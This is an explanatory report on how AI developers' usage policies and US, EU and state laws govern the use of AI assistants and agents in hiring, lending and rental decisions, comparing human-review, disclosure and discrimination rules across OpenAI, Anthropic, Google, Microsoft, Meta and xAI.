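# Usage policies and laws on AI-made decisions in hiring, credit and housing

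## What an eligibility decision is and where an AI assistant enters it

Employers decide whom to interview, lenders decide whom to lend to and at what rate, and landlords decide who gets the flat. Many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. Some buy software designed for screening. Others ask a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot or agent such as ChatGPT or Claude that was not designed for screening people but can do it on request. Several kinds of rule restrict the practice. AI developers, the companies that train and supply the models, publish usage policies, which are contract terms that prohibit some uses of a model and allow others only under conditions. The European Union, New York City and Colorado have passed laws on automated decisions. Older anti-discrimination statutes apply whether or not a computer took part.

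An eligibility decision determines whether a particular person gets a job, credit or a home, or on what terms. The definition includes terms because a bad enough offer works as a refusal. For example, a landlord who accepts an applicant but demands a year's rent in advance has in effect refused them if they can't pay it.

Legislators and regulators use their own terms for much the same thing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the term "consequential decision" for one that affects a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in a listed field. A worse price counts only if it is reasonably likely to limit or effectively deny access. California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) use the term "significant decision", which Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape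 the AI Business Landscape* describes as one that results in the provision or denial of lending, housing, work, education or health care. Both states cover jobs, credit and housing, and Colorado also covers insurance and public benefits.

Advertising is not an eligibility decision. A letting agent who pays to show a flat only to people under 40 influences who hears about it, but nobody has yet applied or been turned down. The Colorado General Assembly excluded advertising, marketing and search from its definition, and California's regulator left out behavioural advertising, as AdExchanger's *Behavioral Ads Get A Break But Not A Free Pass* reports. Those exclusions apply only to the two states' own rules on automated decisions. The EU's AI Act regulates AI that places targeted job adverts, and older discrimination law also applies to adverts. US federal agencies have pursued rental platforms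 over allegedly discriminatory adverts and obtained settlements that require better compliance with the Fair Housing Act, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Administrative work isn't an eligibility decision either, unless it affects who is selected. An assistant that books interviews for applicants a manager has already picked is doing administrative work. If it offers slots only to applicants who answer within the hour, it has started to select among them.

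Advice is the hardest of these related tasks to tell apart from an eligibility decision. Avail, which sells software to landlords, found that the landlords it surveyed most often used AI to work through tenancy problems and local rules (21.2%) and to draft legal notices or lease wording (14.7%). A question about the legal limit on deposits doesn't concern any particular applicant. But an answer to "Is this woman a safe tenant?" is a recommendation on whether she gets the flat, even though the question also sounds like a request for advice.

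### Four roles for the AI system

How much of the decision the software makes varies a great deal, and the rules vary with it.

In its lightest role, an AI assistant summarises a file, and a person reads the summary and decides. Colorado exempts this use, provided that the system does not also produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This condition is sensible, but a summary can still affect the decision through what it includes or omits. For example, it might mention an eight-month gap in someone's employment but leave out the explanation that she was nursing a parent. She may then miss out on an interview because of the summary, even though it contains no score or recommendation.

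Scoring gives each person a number, and ranking puts people in order. Lenders did this with statistics long before anyone called it AI. The European Banking Authority, which monitors the EU's banks, lists creditworthiness assessment and document summarising under separate headings in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025). A ranking's effect on an applicant depends on how far down the list the reader goes. If 300 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 20 files, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 280, although its output contained no rejections.

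A system that recommends goes a step further and names an outcome, such as approving a loan, declining it, or interviewing three particular candidates. Barnes (2026), in *AI adoption is surging, but are lenders' data systems ready?*, reports a survey by the credit bureau Experian of 102 senior decision-makers in Australian lending, 72% of whom said they used AI agents to give underwriters recommendations or decision support. Experian sells to this market, so the figure deserves some caution. The underwriter can still overrule the recommendation, and much of the law depends on whether that power is real. Human review means a check by a person with power to change the outcome. According to Bloomberg Government, California's rules require the reviewer to be able to interpret the output, to weigh it with other relevant information, and to have authority to make or change the decision. A manager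 who approves forty recommendations in ten minutes has that authority but does not weigh the other information.

Finally, the software can carry out the outcome without a person, such as by sending a rejection email or opening a loan account. An outcome falls into this category if nobody with the power to decide otherwise considered the case before the output took effect. If a manager has decided and the software only delivers the news, that is administration again.

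Real tools can fit more than one of these categories. Tenant-screening software draws on credit scores, rental history and criminal records, and RICS, the professional body for surveyors, notes in *Tenant Application Screening* that the output usually isn't a simple yes. In hiring, some employers set a fixed rule, such as requiring a licence to get an interview, and have software apply it to everyone. A person chooses the rule once, without seeing any of the people it will exclude.

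### How many organisations do this

Good figures for screening alone are scarce because surveys tend to count all uses of AI together. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a report by SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. The recruiting figure includes writing job adverts and scheduling interviews, so the share that screens people with AI is at most 27% and probably much lower. SHRM surveyed its research panel in December 2025 but did not weight the answers, and it gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. SHRM's *AI in HR* (2025) had put the use of AI in human-resources tasks at 43%, up from 26% in 2024. The apparent drop from 43% to 39% may be due more to differences in who answered than to employers giving up AI.

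CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a much larger figure from Resume Genius, which sells CV-writing tools and found that nearly 80% of hiring managers use AI. About 19% said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that people have set, and 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. These answers suggest that rejection by software alone is a minority practice, though some managers may be unwilling to admit to it.

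The EBA found that 92% of EU banks deploy AI, but this figure includes uses such as fraud detection and meeting minutes, and the EBA gives no separate share for credit scoring. Its examples of uses for general-purpose models and agents are drafting, coding, summarising, customer service and fraud alerts, and do not include credit scoring. AI use is hardest to measure among landlords. In the Avail survey, 65.2% of landlords used digital tools for tenant screening, but a digital tool can be an ordinary online credit check that doesn't use AI.

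### Ten CVs and the people behind them

Suppose a recruiter has ten CVs for one vacancy. She pastes them all into a general-purpose AI assistant and asks for the best three. Within seconds, it returns three names with a sentence of reasons for each. She invites those three, and the other seven people hear nothing.

She asked the assistant to rank and recommend, but slightly different wording would have changed its role. It would have been summarising if she had asked for a paragraph on each CV, and scoring if she had asked for marks out of a hundred. If it were an agent with access to her mailbox and she had told it to invite the best three and turn down the rest, it would have carried out the decision. She did not need to buy hiring software or tell anyone in the company, and nobody else can tell whether she read all ten CVs, or any of them, before accepting the answer.

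Up to four parties stand in a chain here. The AI developer trains the model. An operator builds a product on that model and sets its instructions; a start-up selling a hiring tool that runs on an OpenAI model would be one. The user types the request. The applicant is the person the request is about. In the ten-CV case the recruiter goes straight to the developer's own assistant, so there is no separate operator. In other cases one organisation fills two places. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of the financial firms surveyed ran internal workflows on external foundation models, meaning large general models that another company trained. OpenAI supplied 76% of the firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. A bank that builds its own loan-file tool this way is the operator, and its loan officers are the users. (The EU and Colorado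 statutes call the organisation that uses a system in its own decisions the "deployer".)

The developer has a contract with the operator, and the operator has one with the user. The applicant is not a party to either contract and may not know that the developer was involved. If the recruiter breaks the usage policy, the developer can close the recruiter's account, but this does not help the seven people the recruiter did not call.

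The applicant is also harmed most by a mistake. Say the assistant misreads "2019–2024" and credits an applicant with one year of experience instead of five. The recruiter sees a weak candidate and hires someone else, who is competent. The recruiter has saved an hour and has no reason to go back and check. The applicant has lost the job and cannot correct the error because she never saw it. Renters face the same problem. The GAO warned that they may struggle to understand the basis of an algorithm's screening decision and that owners may struggle to explain it, so asking the landlord may not help. It also recorded enforcement actions against tenant-screening companies for using inaccurate or outdated data.

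### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Some of the harm affects individuals more or less at random, as with the misread date. When the harm is linked to race, sex or age, discrimination law applies, and US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination.

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, and the motive makes it unlawful. For example, a landlord might hear a foreign surname on the phone, say the flat is taken, and then offer it to the next caller, who earns the same.

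Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended to discriminate. For example, an employer might discard every CV with a gap of more than a year. The rule does not mention sex, but if more women than men in the pool have such a gap because they were raising children, it removes more women, and the employer then has to show that the job requires the rule.

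Most of these claims arise under four federal statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. In a letter about hiring tests, the EEOC (2000) explained that an employer can be liable for a neutral practice even if it did not intend to discriminate. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. The Fair Housing Act covers renting, selling and financing homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending.

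Disparate impact does not have equal force under all four statutes. In Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), the US Supreme Court held five to three that older workers can bring disparate impact claims, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. The Court made these claims narrower than those under Title VII because the age statute permits distinctions based on reasonable factors other than age. It accepted disparate impact claims in housing in 2015 but has never decided whether the law allows them in credit. Since 2025, the federal government has retreated from enforcing the doctrine.

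The distinction matters for AI because intent is hard to locate. The recruiter who asked for the best three of ten CVs may not have thought about anyone's age, and a court would struggle to find a motive in the assistant. If the assistant does tend to pass over older applicants, the pattern would be visible only in the outcomes of thousands of such requests. Ten CVs are far too few to reveal it, and each recruiter sees only their own requests.

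### Three questions for every rule

Whether a rule would help the seven people who heard nothing depends on what triggers it, who has to comply, and what the applicant gets. The trigger might be the purpose the software was sold for, how a customer used it, or how much its output influenced the decision. The duty to comply might fall on the developer, the operator or the employer. The applicant might get a notice, reasons, a review by a human, a right to sue, or nothing.

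The older statutes already differ in what triggers a duty, who owes it and what the applicant receives. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that gives the reasons or tells her how to obtain them. Title VII applies to hiring with or without software, and its duties fall chiefly on employers. A rejected applicant can complain to the EEOC and later sue. But the employer does not have to tell her that an assistant ranked her CV, so she has to suspect that it did before she can complain about it.

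## OpenAI's rule against high-stakes automation without human review

OpenAI's usage policy applies to everyone who uses its services, from a landlord with a free ChatGPT account to a bank that builds its own tools on OpenAI's models. The version of *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on November 20, 2026 prohibits the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI defines an action as any decision, transaction, submission or other step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or comparable interests. Its twelve examples of sensitive areas include housing, employment, and financial activities and credit.

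A use breaks this rule only if software carries out a step that materially affects someone and no human reviews that step. A letting agent who connects ChatGPT to the office mailbox and tells it to refuse the weaker tenancy applications overnight breaks the rule on any reading. The case is less clear for a recruiter who asks ChatGPT to pick the best three of ten CVs and then sends the invitations herself, because a human acted but may never have looked at the other seven.

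### From "decisions" to "actions"

The older version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, 2025, stays in force until November 20. Its clause on automation covers "high-stakes decisions" and lists areas without explaining what makes a decision high-stakes. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* presents the new wording as a clarification.

The change matters most for agents, which can fill in forms, make payments and send messages as well as write text. A landlord might require income of at least three times the rent and have an agent apply that rule and send the refusals. Under the 2025 wording, he could argue that he made the decision when he chose the rule and that the agent only carried it out. Under the new wording, the refusal email is itself an action with a material effect, so someone has to review it. The same applies when a lender's agent cuts a customer's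 credit limit, or when a letting agency's agent returns one applicant's holding deposit and so releases the flat to another.

The rule is less clear when a manager chooses whom to reject and an agent then writes and sends the emails, because the manager has reviewed the decision but not the agent's action. The sensible reading is that this is enough, since the email adds nothing to the manager's choice unless the agent makes a mistake, such as emailing a different applicant with the same name. But OpenAI doesn't specify when the review has to happen or what the reviewer has to see.

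The word "submissions" may also cover job applicants. A job seeker whose AI agent sends 200 applications overnight without her reading them has automated steps that affect her own employment. The clause does not exclude this use, though OpenAI probably did not have it in mind.

OpenAI had already written separate guidelines for agents. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited automated decisions "without human involvement" on credit, employment or housing. Involvement is a weaker requirement than review, because the landlord who typed in the income rule was involved. The same guidelines prohibited users from automating stock trades or other investment transactions at all, whereas the housing rule restricted only decisions.

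### How the human-review condition came in

OpenAI used to vet products before they launched. Its policy changelog lists case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and an "App Review" procedure a year later. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring operators to wait for approval, and that November it dropped registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring. Since then, the usage policy has not required a start-up to register a CV-ranking tool with OpenAI before selling it.

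The changelog summarizes each revision in a sentence or two without reproducing the old clauses, so the best evidence for the wording in early 2024 is indirect. launch.bz (2024), a different company, published a policy dated January 10, 2024, the same day as one of OpenAI's revisions. It prohibits automated decisions on credit, employment and housing, with no exception for human review, and lists the areas in the same order as OpenAI's later guidelines for agents. The matching date and order suggest, but don't prove, that launch.bz copied OpenAI's text. TechCrunch's *Google says customers can use its AI in 'high-risk' domains* (2024) also suggests that OpenAI's rule had no exception for human review. It reported in December 2024 that OpenAI prohibited high-risk automated decisions entirely, while Google allowed them under human supervision and Anthropic required supervision by a qualified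 professional.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* included the condition "without human review" by October 3, 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the clause unchanged on July 26, 2026.

The relaxation may have been smaller than the move from a flat ban to a conditional one suggests. An "automated decision" can mean one that no human takes part in, and in that sense the old ban never covered a recruiter who made up her own mind. Google's policy changed in much the same way. The earlier version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* listed automated decisions without mentioning supervision. The December 2024 version mentions it, but Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had introduced no new policies. Still, a cautious customer who read OpenAI's earlier wording would not have used the model for such decisions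 at all, whereas since 2025 that customer has only needed to add a human reviewer.

### What counts as review

OpenAI does not define human review or specify who the reviewer must be, what they must read, whether they need the power to change the outcome, or whether checking a sample is enough. Under its policy, a manager who approves forty recommendations in ten minutes could plausibly claim to have reviewed them all. The same manager would fail California's test for a reviewer, which is much more exact.

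The clause also doesn't prohibit ranking people for a human to choose from. When a recruiter opens only the top 20 of 300 ranked files, it is unclear whether she has reviewed the exclusion of the other 280. One could argue that each exclusion has a material effect and so needs its own review, or that she reviewed the list as a whole because she could have scrolled down. I expect most employers to prefer the second reading, which requires no extra work, and the wording doesn't rule it out.

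The usage policy also doesn't require anyone to tell the applicant that AI was used. OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT agent come closest, prohibiting users from misrepresenting or concealing the role of AI in a task or interaction. A landlord who hides that an agent handled the applications may be in breach. For ordinary chats, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, has a narrower ban on passing off output as human-made, and a recruiter who sends a rejection without mentioning ChatGPT has made no false claim.

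The same contract has a much stricter rule in its passage on accuracy. Individual users "must not use any Output relating to a person" for purposes that could have a legal or material impact on that person, such as credit, employment or housing decisions. The rule makes no exception for human review. If the recruiter used a personal ChatGPT account under these terms, she broke them by acting on the three names, however carefully she had read the CVs. If her employer had given her ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's separate business terms would apply instead, together with the usage policy, and the same request could be acceptable.

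### Screening by behaviour or personal traits

Under privacy, OpenAI's usage policy also prohibits evaluating or classifying individuals "based on their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", including social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. This ban, too, has no exception for human review. If it covers candidate screening, a recruiter who uses the tool for that purpose breaks the policy even if they check the results.

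OpenAI's ban on evaluating people by their personal traits or social behaviour fits better with its high-stakes clause if the ban is read narrowly. It would then cover temperament and conduct towards other people, but not licences, qualifications, years of experience or income, which are facts about what a person has done or can pay. The widest reading would cover nearly all screening, because ranking ten CVs means evaluating ten individuals, and someone could call diligence, or even experience, a personal trait. That would make the high-stakes clause almost pointless for hiring, since OpenAI would be requiring human review of something it had already prohibited.

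On that reading, the outcome depends on what the user asks. Asking which applicants have a forklift licence is acceptable, but asking which of them seems the most conscientious probably is not. A landlord who pastes in applicants' social-media posts to find out who throws parties is clearly in breach. A recruiter who has the assistant guess ages from graduation years is inferring a sensitive attribute. "Give me the best three" is harder to judge because it names no criterion. The assistant may go by qualifications or by how confident the cover letters sound, and the user may not know which.

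Other companies have limited comparable bans to harmful cases. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct prohibits social scoring and predictive profiling that would lead to discriminatory, unfair or otherwise harmful treatment. Meta's general AI terms banned classifying people by behaviour or traits where this led to unfavourable treatment, until Meta removed the ban, according to *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, an undated newsletter from Somantix Ledger. OpenAI's ban has no such limit, which is one reason it is so hard to tell exactly what it covers.

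### The same clause at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the April 2025 version of Microsoft's code are the most similar to OpenAI's rule. xAI, the maker of Grok, now appears as SpaceXSI on its policy page, and its current policy took effect on August 14 (SpaceXSI, 2026). Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers models that customers can download and run themselves.

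| Company | Prohibited use | Human role | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Automated decisions with a material detrimental impact on individual rights, for example in employment, finance or housing | Human supervision | No duty to tell the applicant; users must not deceive others by claiming that only a human created the content |
| Microsoft | Decisions or actions in applications that may seriously affect a person's finances, job prospects or life opportunities | "Appropriate human oversight" | Customers must disclose decisions and actions generated by AI |
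| Meta (Llama 4) | Discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in employment, credit and housing | None in this clause | None in this clause |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | High-stakes automated decisions, including those on credit, employment and housing | No exception for human review | Users must be transparent about their use of AI |

Google's clause covers only decisions with a "detrimental" effect on "individual rights", so an unsupervised model that refuses a loan may breach it, but one that approves a loan does not. The clause probably also covers an unsupervised model that refuses someone a flat, because Google lists housing among its examples, although a landlord could argue that nobody has a right to a particular flat.

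Microsoft extended its rule to actions before OpenAI did. Its earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* prohibited customers only from making decisions without oversight, and the 2025 code added taking actions. The 2025 code also comes closest to explaining what oversight involves. Customers who build autonomous systems must give people the means to monitor the system, detect anomalies and intervene, especially where an action is sensitive or irreversible. The disclosure duty is meant to stop users from being deceived, or deceiving others, about whether a human made a decision. That seems to protect an applicant whose rejection letter carries the name of a manager who never saw the file, although Microsoft does not mention applicants.

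xAI's clause is the strictest of the four if one reads it alone. But the company placed it in a list of ways of "not complying with laws or regulations", and a customer could argue from the heading that the ban reaches only automated decisions that are already illegal. The plain words of the item don't contain that limit.

Unlike OpenAI's rule, Meta's clause for Llama 4 restricts the outcome of a decision, however it is made. Under this clause, an employer could let the model reject people without human review, as long as the rejections were not discriminatory or otherwise unlawful or harmful. Meta is stricter about data from its social networks. Its Platform Terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, prohibit using this data to determine eligibility for housing, employment or credit, with or without human involvement. The Model API terms of August 5, 2026, which ConductAtlas also reproduces, cover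 Meta's newer models. They make customers responsible for actions taken on their behalf and require them to follow a separate acceptable use policy.

### Monitoring, penalties and appeals

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and described them as legally binding. Customers owe these obligations to the developer, which decides whether to act on a breach. OpenAI monitors use of its services, can withdraw access or impose other penalties, and lets customers appeal. Partners can apply for exceptions, which OpenAI grants case by case, and express permissions in existing agreements remain valid after the November update. A large employer or lender could therefore have permission to do something that the public policy prohibits.

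Google's procedure is more gradual. According to the help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, notifies users of confirmed violations, and may restrict their accounts if they repeat them. Users can appeal. The page's examples of misuse include fraud, privacy violations and attempts to bypass safety protections, but not automated decisions about people. Microsoft can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and SpaceXSI can suspend or terminate an account.

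Outsiders know little about how often any of this happens. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers it covered published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Those figures come from a 2023 index, and some companies have since published more, including Google on its help page.

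A rule about human review is also unusually hard to monitor. OpenAI's systems can detect that someone pasted in ten CVs and asked for the best three, but not whether she then read the CVs, because she would do that in another window or on paper. An agent gives the developer more evidence, because its log records whether it paused for approval before sending rejections, although a manager might have approved them in a meeting beforehand. The change from "decisions" to "actions" may therefore make the rule somewhat easier to enforce, at least against customers who let an agent send the rejections.

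Applicants have little role in enforcing the rule. They can report misuse to OpenAI if they learn of it, but the appeal process is for customers whose accounts OpenAI has restricted. If an applicant brings a claim against OpenAI over a business's use of ChatGPT under the individual terms, the business must cover OpenAI's costs, as far as the law allows.

The policy and enforcement pages of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the Meta terms described above, describe no case of a penalty over a hiring, credit or housing decision. The companies may have closed accounts for this without publishing it, since they notify the account holder and the policies do not require them to tell the person who was turned down.

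## Anthropic's rules for recommendations about credit, housing and jobs

Anthropic's conditions apply even when its model, Claude, only makes a recommendation, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only when software takes a high-stakes step without human review. Under Anthropic's usage policy that takes effect on November 12, 2026, a recruiter who has Claude rank ten CVs must tell the applicants that she used AI and make sure a qualified person reviews the ranking before she acts on it. Three years earlier, Anthropic had prohibited businesses from automating such decisions at all.

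### From a ban to conditions

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, effective September 15, 2023, prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about a person's creditworthiness, employability, or eligibility for financial products or housing, "including leases and home loans". The policy made no exception for decisions with human review. But, as with OpenAI's earlier ban, an employer could argue that a decision was not automated if a recruiter made the final choice. A private landlord with one flat could also argue that he was not a business.

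The same document already contained the conditions that later replaced the bans. A business that used Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional review the advice first, and had to disclose that it used Anthropic's services. A lender could therefore use Claude to advise a customer about mortgages, but not to decide automatically whether to give her one.

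Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, 2024, dropped the bans and extended these conditions to loan approvals, CV screening, hiring tools and decisions on housing. A qualified professional in the field had to review a decision about an individual before it became final. The disclosure rule required businesses to inform only their "customers or end users". That probably covered borrowers, who are customers of the bank, but a recruiter could comply without telling job applicants anything, because they are not customers of the employer and do not use the software.

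Anthropic had given its reasons that May in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024). It said that its products can help organisations make decisions, but that some decisions, such as those in healthcare and legal guidance, have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. It described the change as adding requirements. It did not mention that these requirements replaced a ban in hiring, lending and housing, or explain why the ban was no longer needed.

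Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) next narrowed the conditions, so that from September 15, 2025 they would apply only to "consumer-facing" outputs and not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic called this a clarification and gave the growth of enterprise use as the reason. It was a large concession for eligibility decisions, because applicants rarely see what the model wrote. Read literally, the conditions no longer covered a ranking of CVs that Claude produced for a recruiter, though they still covered a chatbot that told an applicant she had been rejected.

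Other wording from that period suggests a broader scope. The 2025 policy required professional review of recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affect people, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, and a rejection fits that description well. But the disclosure rule, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) reproduces, applied only to outputs that a business presented "directly to individuals or consumers". An employer who used Claude's ranking only internally therefore had no clear duty to disclose it.

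Anthropic published the latest version on October 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) and the accompanying post, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), give November 12 as the effective date. The post again presents most of the changes as clarifications, including those to the high-risk requirements. For hiring, the change is more than a clarification, because the requirements are no longer limited to consumer-facing outputs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, writes that once a rule is explicit, teams that build on Claude can be held to it by their customers and their own lawyers, even if Anthropic already enforced it before.

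### What counts as a high-risk recommendation

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas, from medical treatment to immigration status, and uses the term "High-risk AI Recommendation" for a recommendation in any of them. What matters is the subject of the recommendation. It makes no difference whether the user bought screening software or typed a question into a chatbot. The entries for credit, housing and employment cover the following:

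| Area | Getting in | Terms | Scores and rankings | Losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Approving or denying a loan, mortgage or credit line | Amount, rate or limit | Credit scores and creditworthiness assessments used for these decisions | Reducing or closing existing credit |
| Housing | Approving or denying a rental or purchase application | Not listed | Ranking applications | Ending a tenancy, starting eviction or foreclosure |
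| Employment | Screening, advancing, rejecting or hiring candidates | Pay, hours and shifts | Ranking candidates | Demotion, suspension or dismissal |

The housing entry has a gap because it does not mention terms. Suppose Claude advises a landlord to accept a self-employed applicant only if she pays a year's rent in advance. The entry probably covers this, because it is still a recommendation to approve an application, with a condition. But if the landlord has already accepted her and asks Claude how large a deposit to demand, he has a better argument that nothing on the list applies.

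The housing entry doesn't mention scores either, but this matters less. If Claude gives each of six applicants a score out of ten, the landlord has a ranking. A landlord who asks "Is this woman a safe tenant?" is asking Claude whether to approve her, even if no score is involved.

Anthropic's rule on hiring is broader than its rules on credit and housing. A recruiter who asks for the best three of ten CVs gets a ranking, a recommendation to advance three people and an implied recommendation to screen out the other seven.

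### The reviewer and the notice

Before the user acts on a high-risk recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and with a licence if the law requires one for the activity. This wording suits small landlords better than the 2024 policy, which asked for a "qualified professional". A woman who has let out one flat for ten years may not be a professional, but she has the experience. Her nephew, who is minding the flat while she is abroad, probably does not qualify. If he asks Claude which of four applicants to take, he should send her the recommendation before he replies to anyone.

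Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", so it is unclear how thorough the review has to be. A manager who approves forty recommendations in ten minutes would struggle to call that meaningful. It is harder to judge a recruiter who carefully reads Claude's reasons for all ten applicants but never opens their CVs. If Claude has misread "2019–2024" as one year of experience, its reasons will repeat the mistake, and she will probably agree with them. Anthropic does not say whether she must also check the CVs, but the sensible interpretation is that she must, because a review that cannot catch factual errors has little value.

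The wording is clearer about people near the bottom of a long list. Anthropic names screening and rejecting as well as ranking, so a recruiter who opens only the top 20 of 300 files cannot easily claim that Claude made no recommendation about the other 280. She has to review their exclusion too, although Anthropic does not specify how many of their files she must read.

The duty to inform applicants improves their position the most. The user must clearly tell the person affected by a decision that AI produced the recommendation behind it. The policy therefore requires the recruiter to notify all ten applicants, including the seven she turned down, because she made a decision about each of them.

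But the notice can be very short. It does not have to name Claude or Anthropic, and the user does not have to give reasons, reveal the ranking or offer an appeal. An applicant told that the employer used AI still cannot tell whether the AI misread her dates, though she now has grounds to ask.

Anthropic does not specify when applicants must receive the notice. Many employers will probably prefer to put it on the application form, which costs nothing and reaches everyone. But a notice that says "We may use AI to assess applications" may not comply, because it does not tell applicants whether the employer used AI in their case.

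### Who has to comply

The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, so a landlord with a personal account has the same duties as a bank. It covers people who use the Claude app, businesses that build on Anthropic's models, customers who get Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and end users of other companies' products that contain Claude.

When a start-up sells a hiring tool built on Claude, the policy covers both the start-up and the employer who uses the tool, and Anthropic does not divide the duties between them. The start-up usually has no contact with applicants and does not know who checks the results. It would have to require review and notice in its contract, and could design the tool so that no rejection goes out until somebody approves it. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that companies with customer-facing chatbots may be exposed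 to the behaviour of their users, and advises them to check their terms of use. This advice also makes sense for sellers of hiring tools.

Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. A public housing authority could therefore have terms that differ from the published ones, and applicants would have no obvious way to find out.

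### Summaries, emails and fixed rules

Anthropic excludes from these rules work that relates to a high-risk recommendation but doesn't provide one. One exclusion covers internal drafting, research, summaries and analysis. For example, a loan officer might ask Claude to condense three years of a plumber's accounts into one page, and then decide on his loan herself. The policy doesn't require her to have a separate reviewer or give notice. But if Claude adds that the plumber looks like a poor risk, it has assessed his creditworthiness, and the policy's entry on credit applies.

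The exclusion is open to abuse in hiring because it covers analysis that is not the "ultimate" recommendation. A recruiter could have Claude rank the candidates, adjust the order slightly and claim that Claude's ranking was only analysis because she made the final shortlist. This reading is probably wrong, since the word "ranking" in the employment entry would then cover almost nothing. Colorado's exemption for summaries is narrower and avoids the problem.

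Anthropic also excludes carrying out a decision that a person has already made. If a manager has rejected seven candidates and tells an agent to write to them, nobody has to review the emails. But if she relied on a ranking by Claude to reject them, she still had to have that ranking reviewed, and the candidates must still be told about it. OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether emails that only carry out a person's decision need review.

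The exclusion for fixed rules goes further, covering any rule, formula or algorithm that Claude applies without exercising judgement about the individual. For example, the landlord mentioned earlier, who requires an income of at least three times the rent, might use Claude to screen applicants for a flat at £1,000 a month. Claude compares each applicant's monthly income with £3,000 and refuses anyone below it. Anthropic requires neither review nor notice here, even if Claude sends the refusals overnight without the landlord's involvement. OpenAI's new wording requires human review of the same refusals.

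The exclusion no longer applies once the landlord's rule requires interpretation. One applicant earns £2,700 a month plus irregular overtime, and another is a freelancer who had two good months and a bad one. Somebody has to judge whether either of them earns £3,000 a month. If Claude makes that judgement, the landlord needs a reviewer, but he may not notice that Claude made one, because he sees only a list of acceptances and refusals.

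Lenders face a similar difficulty with the word "algorithm". A bank might have Claude enter an applicant's details into a statistical scorecard and pass on the result. Claude exercises no judgement, so the exclusion seems to apply, yet the credit entry includes "producing a credit score". The best way to reconcile the two is to say that Claude only applies an algorithm when the bank's scorecard calculates the score, but produces the score when it reads the file and chooses a number itself.

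The other exclusions are easier to apply. They include general information, such as explaining the law on tenancy deposits, and business work that does not concern a specific person, such as writing a job advert.

### Why approvals still need a reviewer

Anthropic waives prior review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, where the law permits. The waiver covers paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. It does not cover loans, tenancies or jobs. A lender who lets Claude judge applications must therefore have someone review the approvals as well as the refusals, whereas Google would let the lender automate the approvals.

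Anthropic does not explain why it leaves these three areas out, but there are plausible reasons. Hiring one candidate or letting a flat to one household usually means refusing others, whereas paying one policyholder's claim does not normally take anything from another. Borrowers have to repay loans, and a loan they cannot afford harms them even though they asked for it. Anthropic also does not regard partial approvals, reduced amounts or conditional approvals as wholly favourable, and many loan offers fall into one of these categories.

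Requiring a reviewer may make people wait longer for good news. A credit union that wants to approve small loans within minutes can't let Claude judge the files and release the money without a reviewer. It could instead turn its criteria into a fixed formula and use that exclusion, and would then need neither the notice nor the review. Anthropic's rules give lenders some incentive to prefer rigid criteria, which may be easier to inspect but can't take account of an unusual applicant.

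### Discrimination and ratings of trustworthiness

Some of Anthropic's prohibitions apply to every use, including uses excluded from the review and notice requirements. Users may not "engage in or promote discriminatory practices" on the basis of protected attributes such as race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability. In 2024, the equivalent clause prohibited only promoting such practices. A recruiter who quietly told Claude to rank women lower would have been engaging in discrimination but hardly promoting it.

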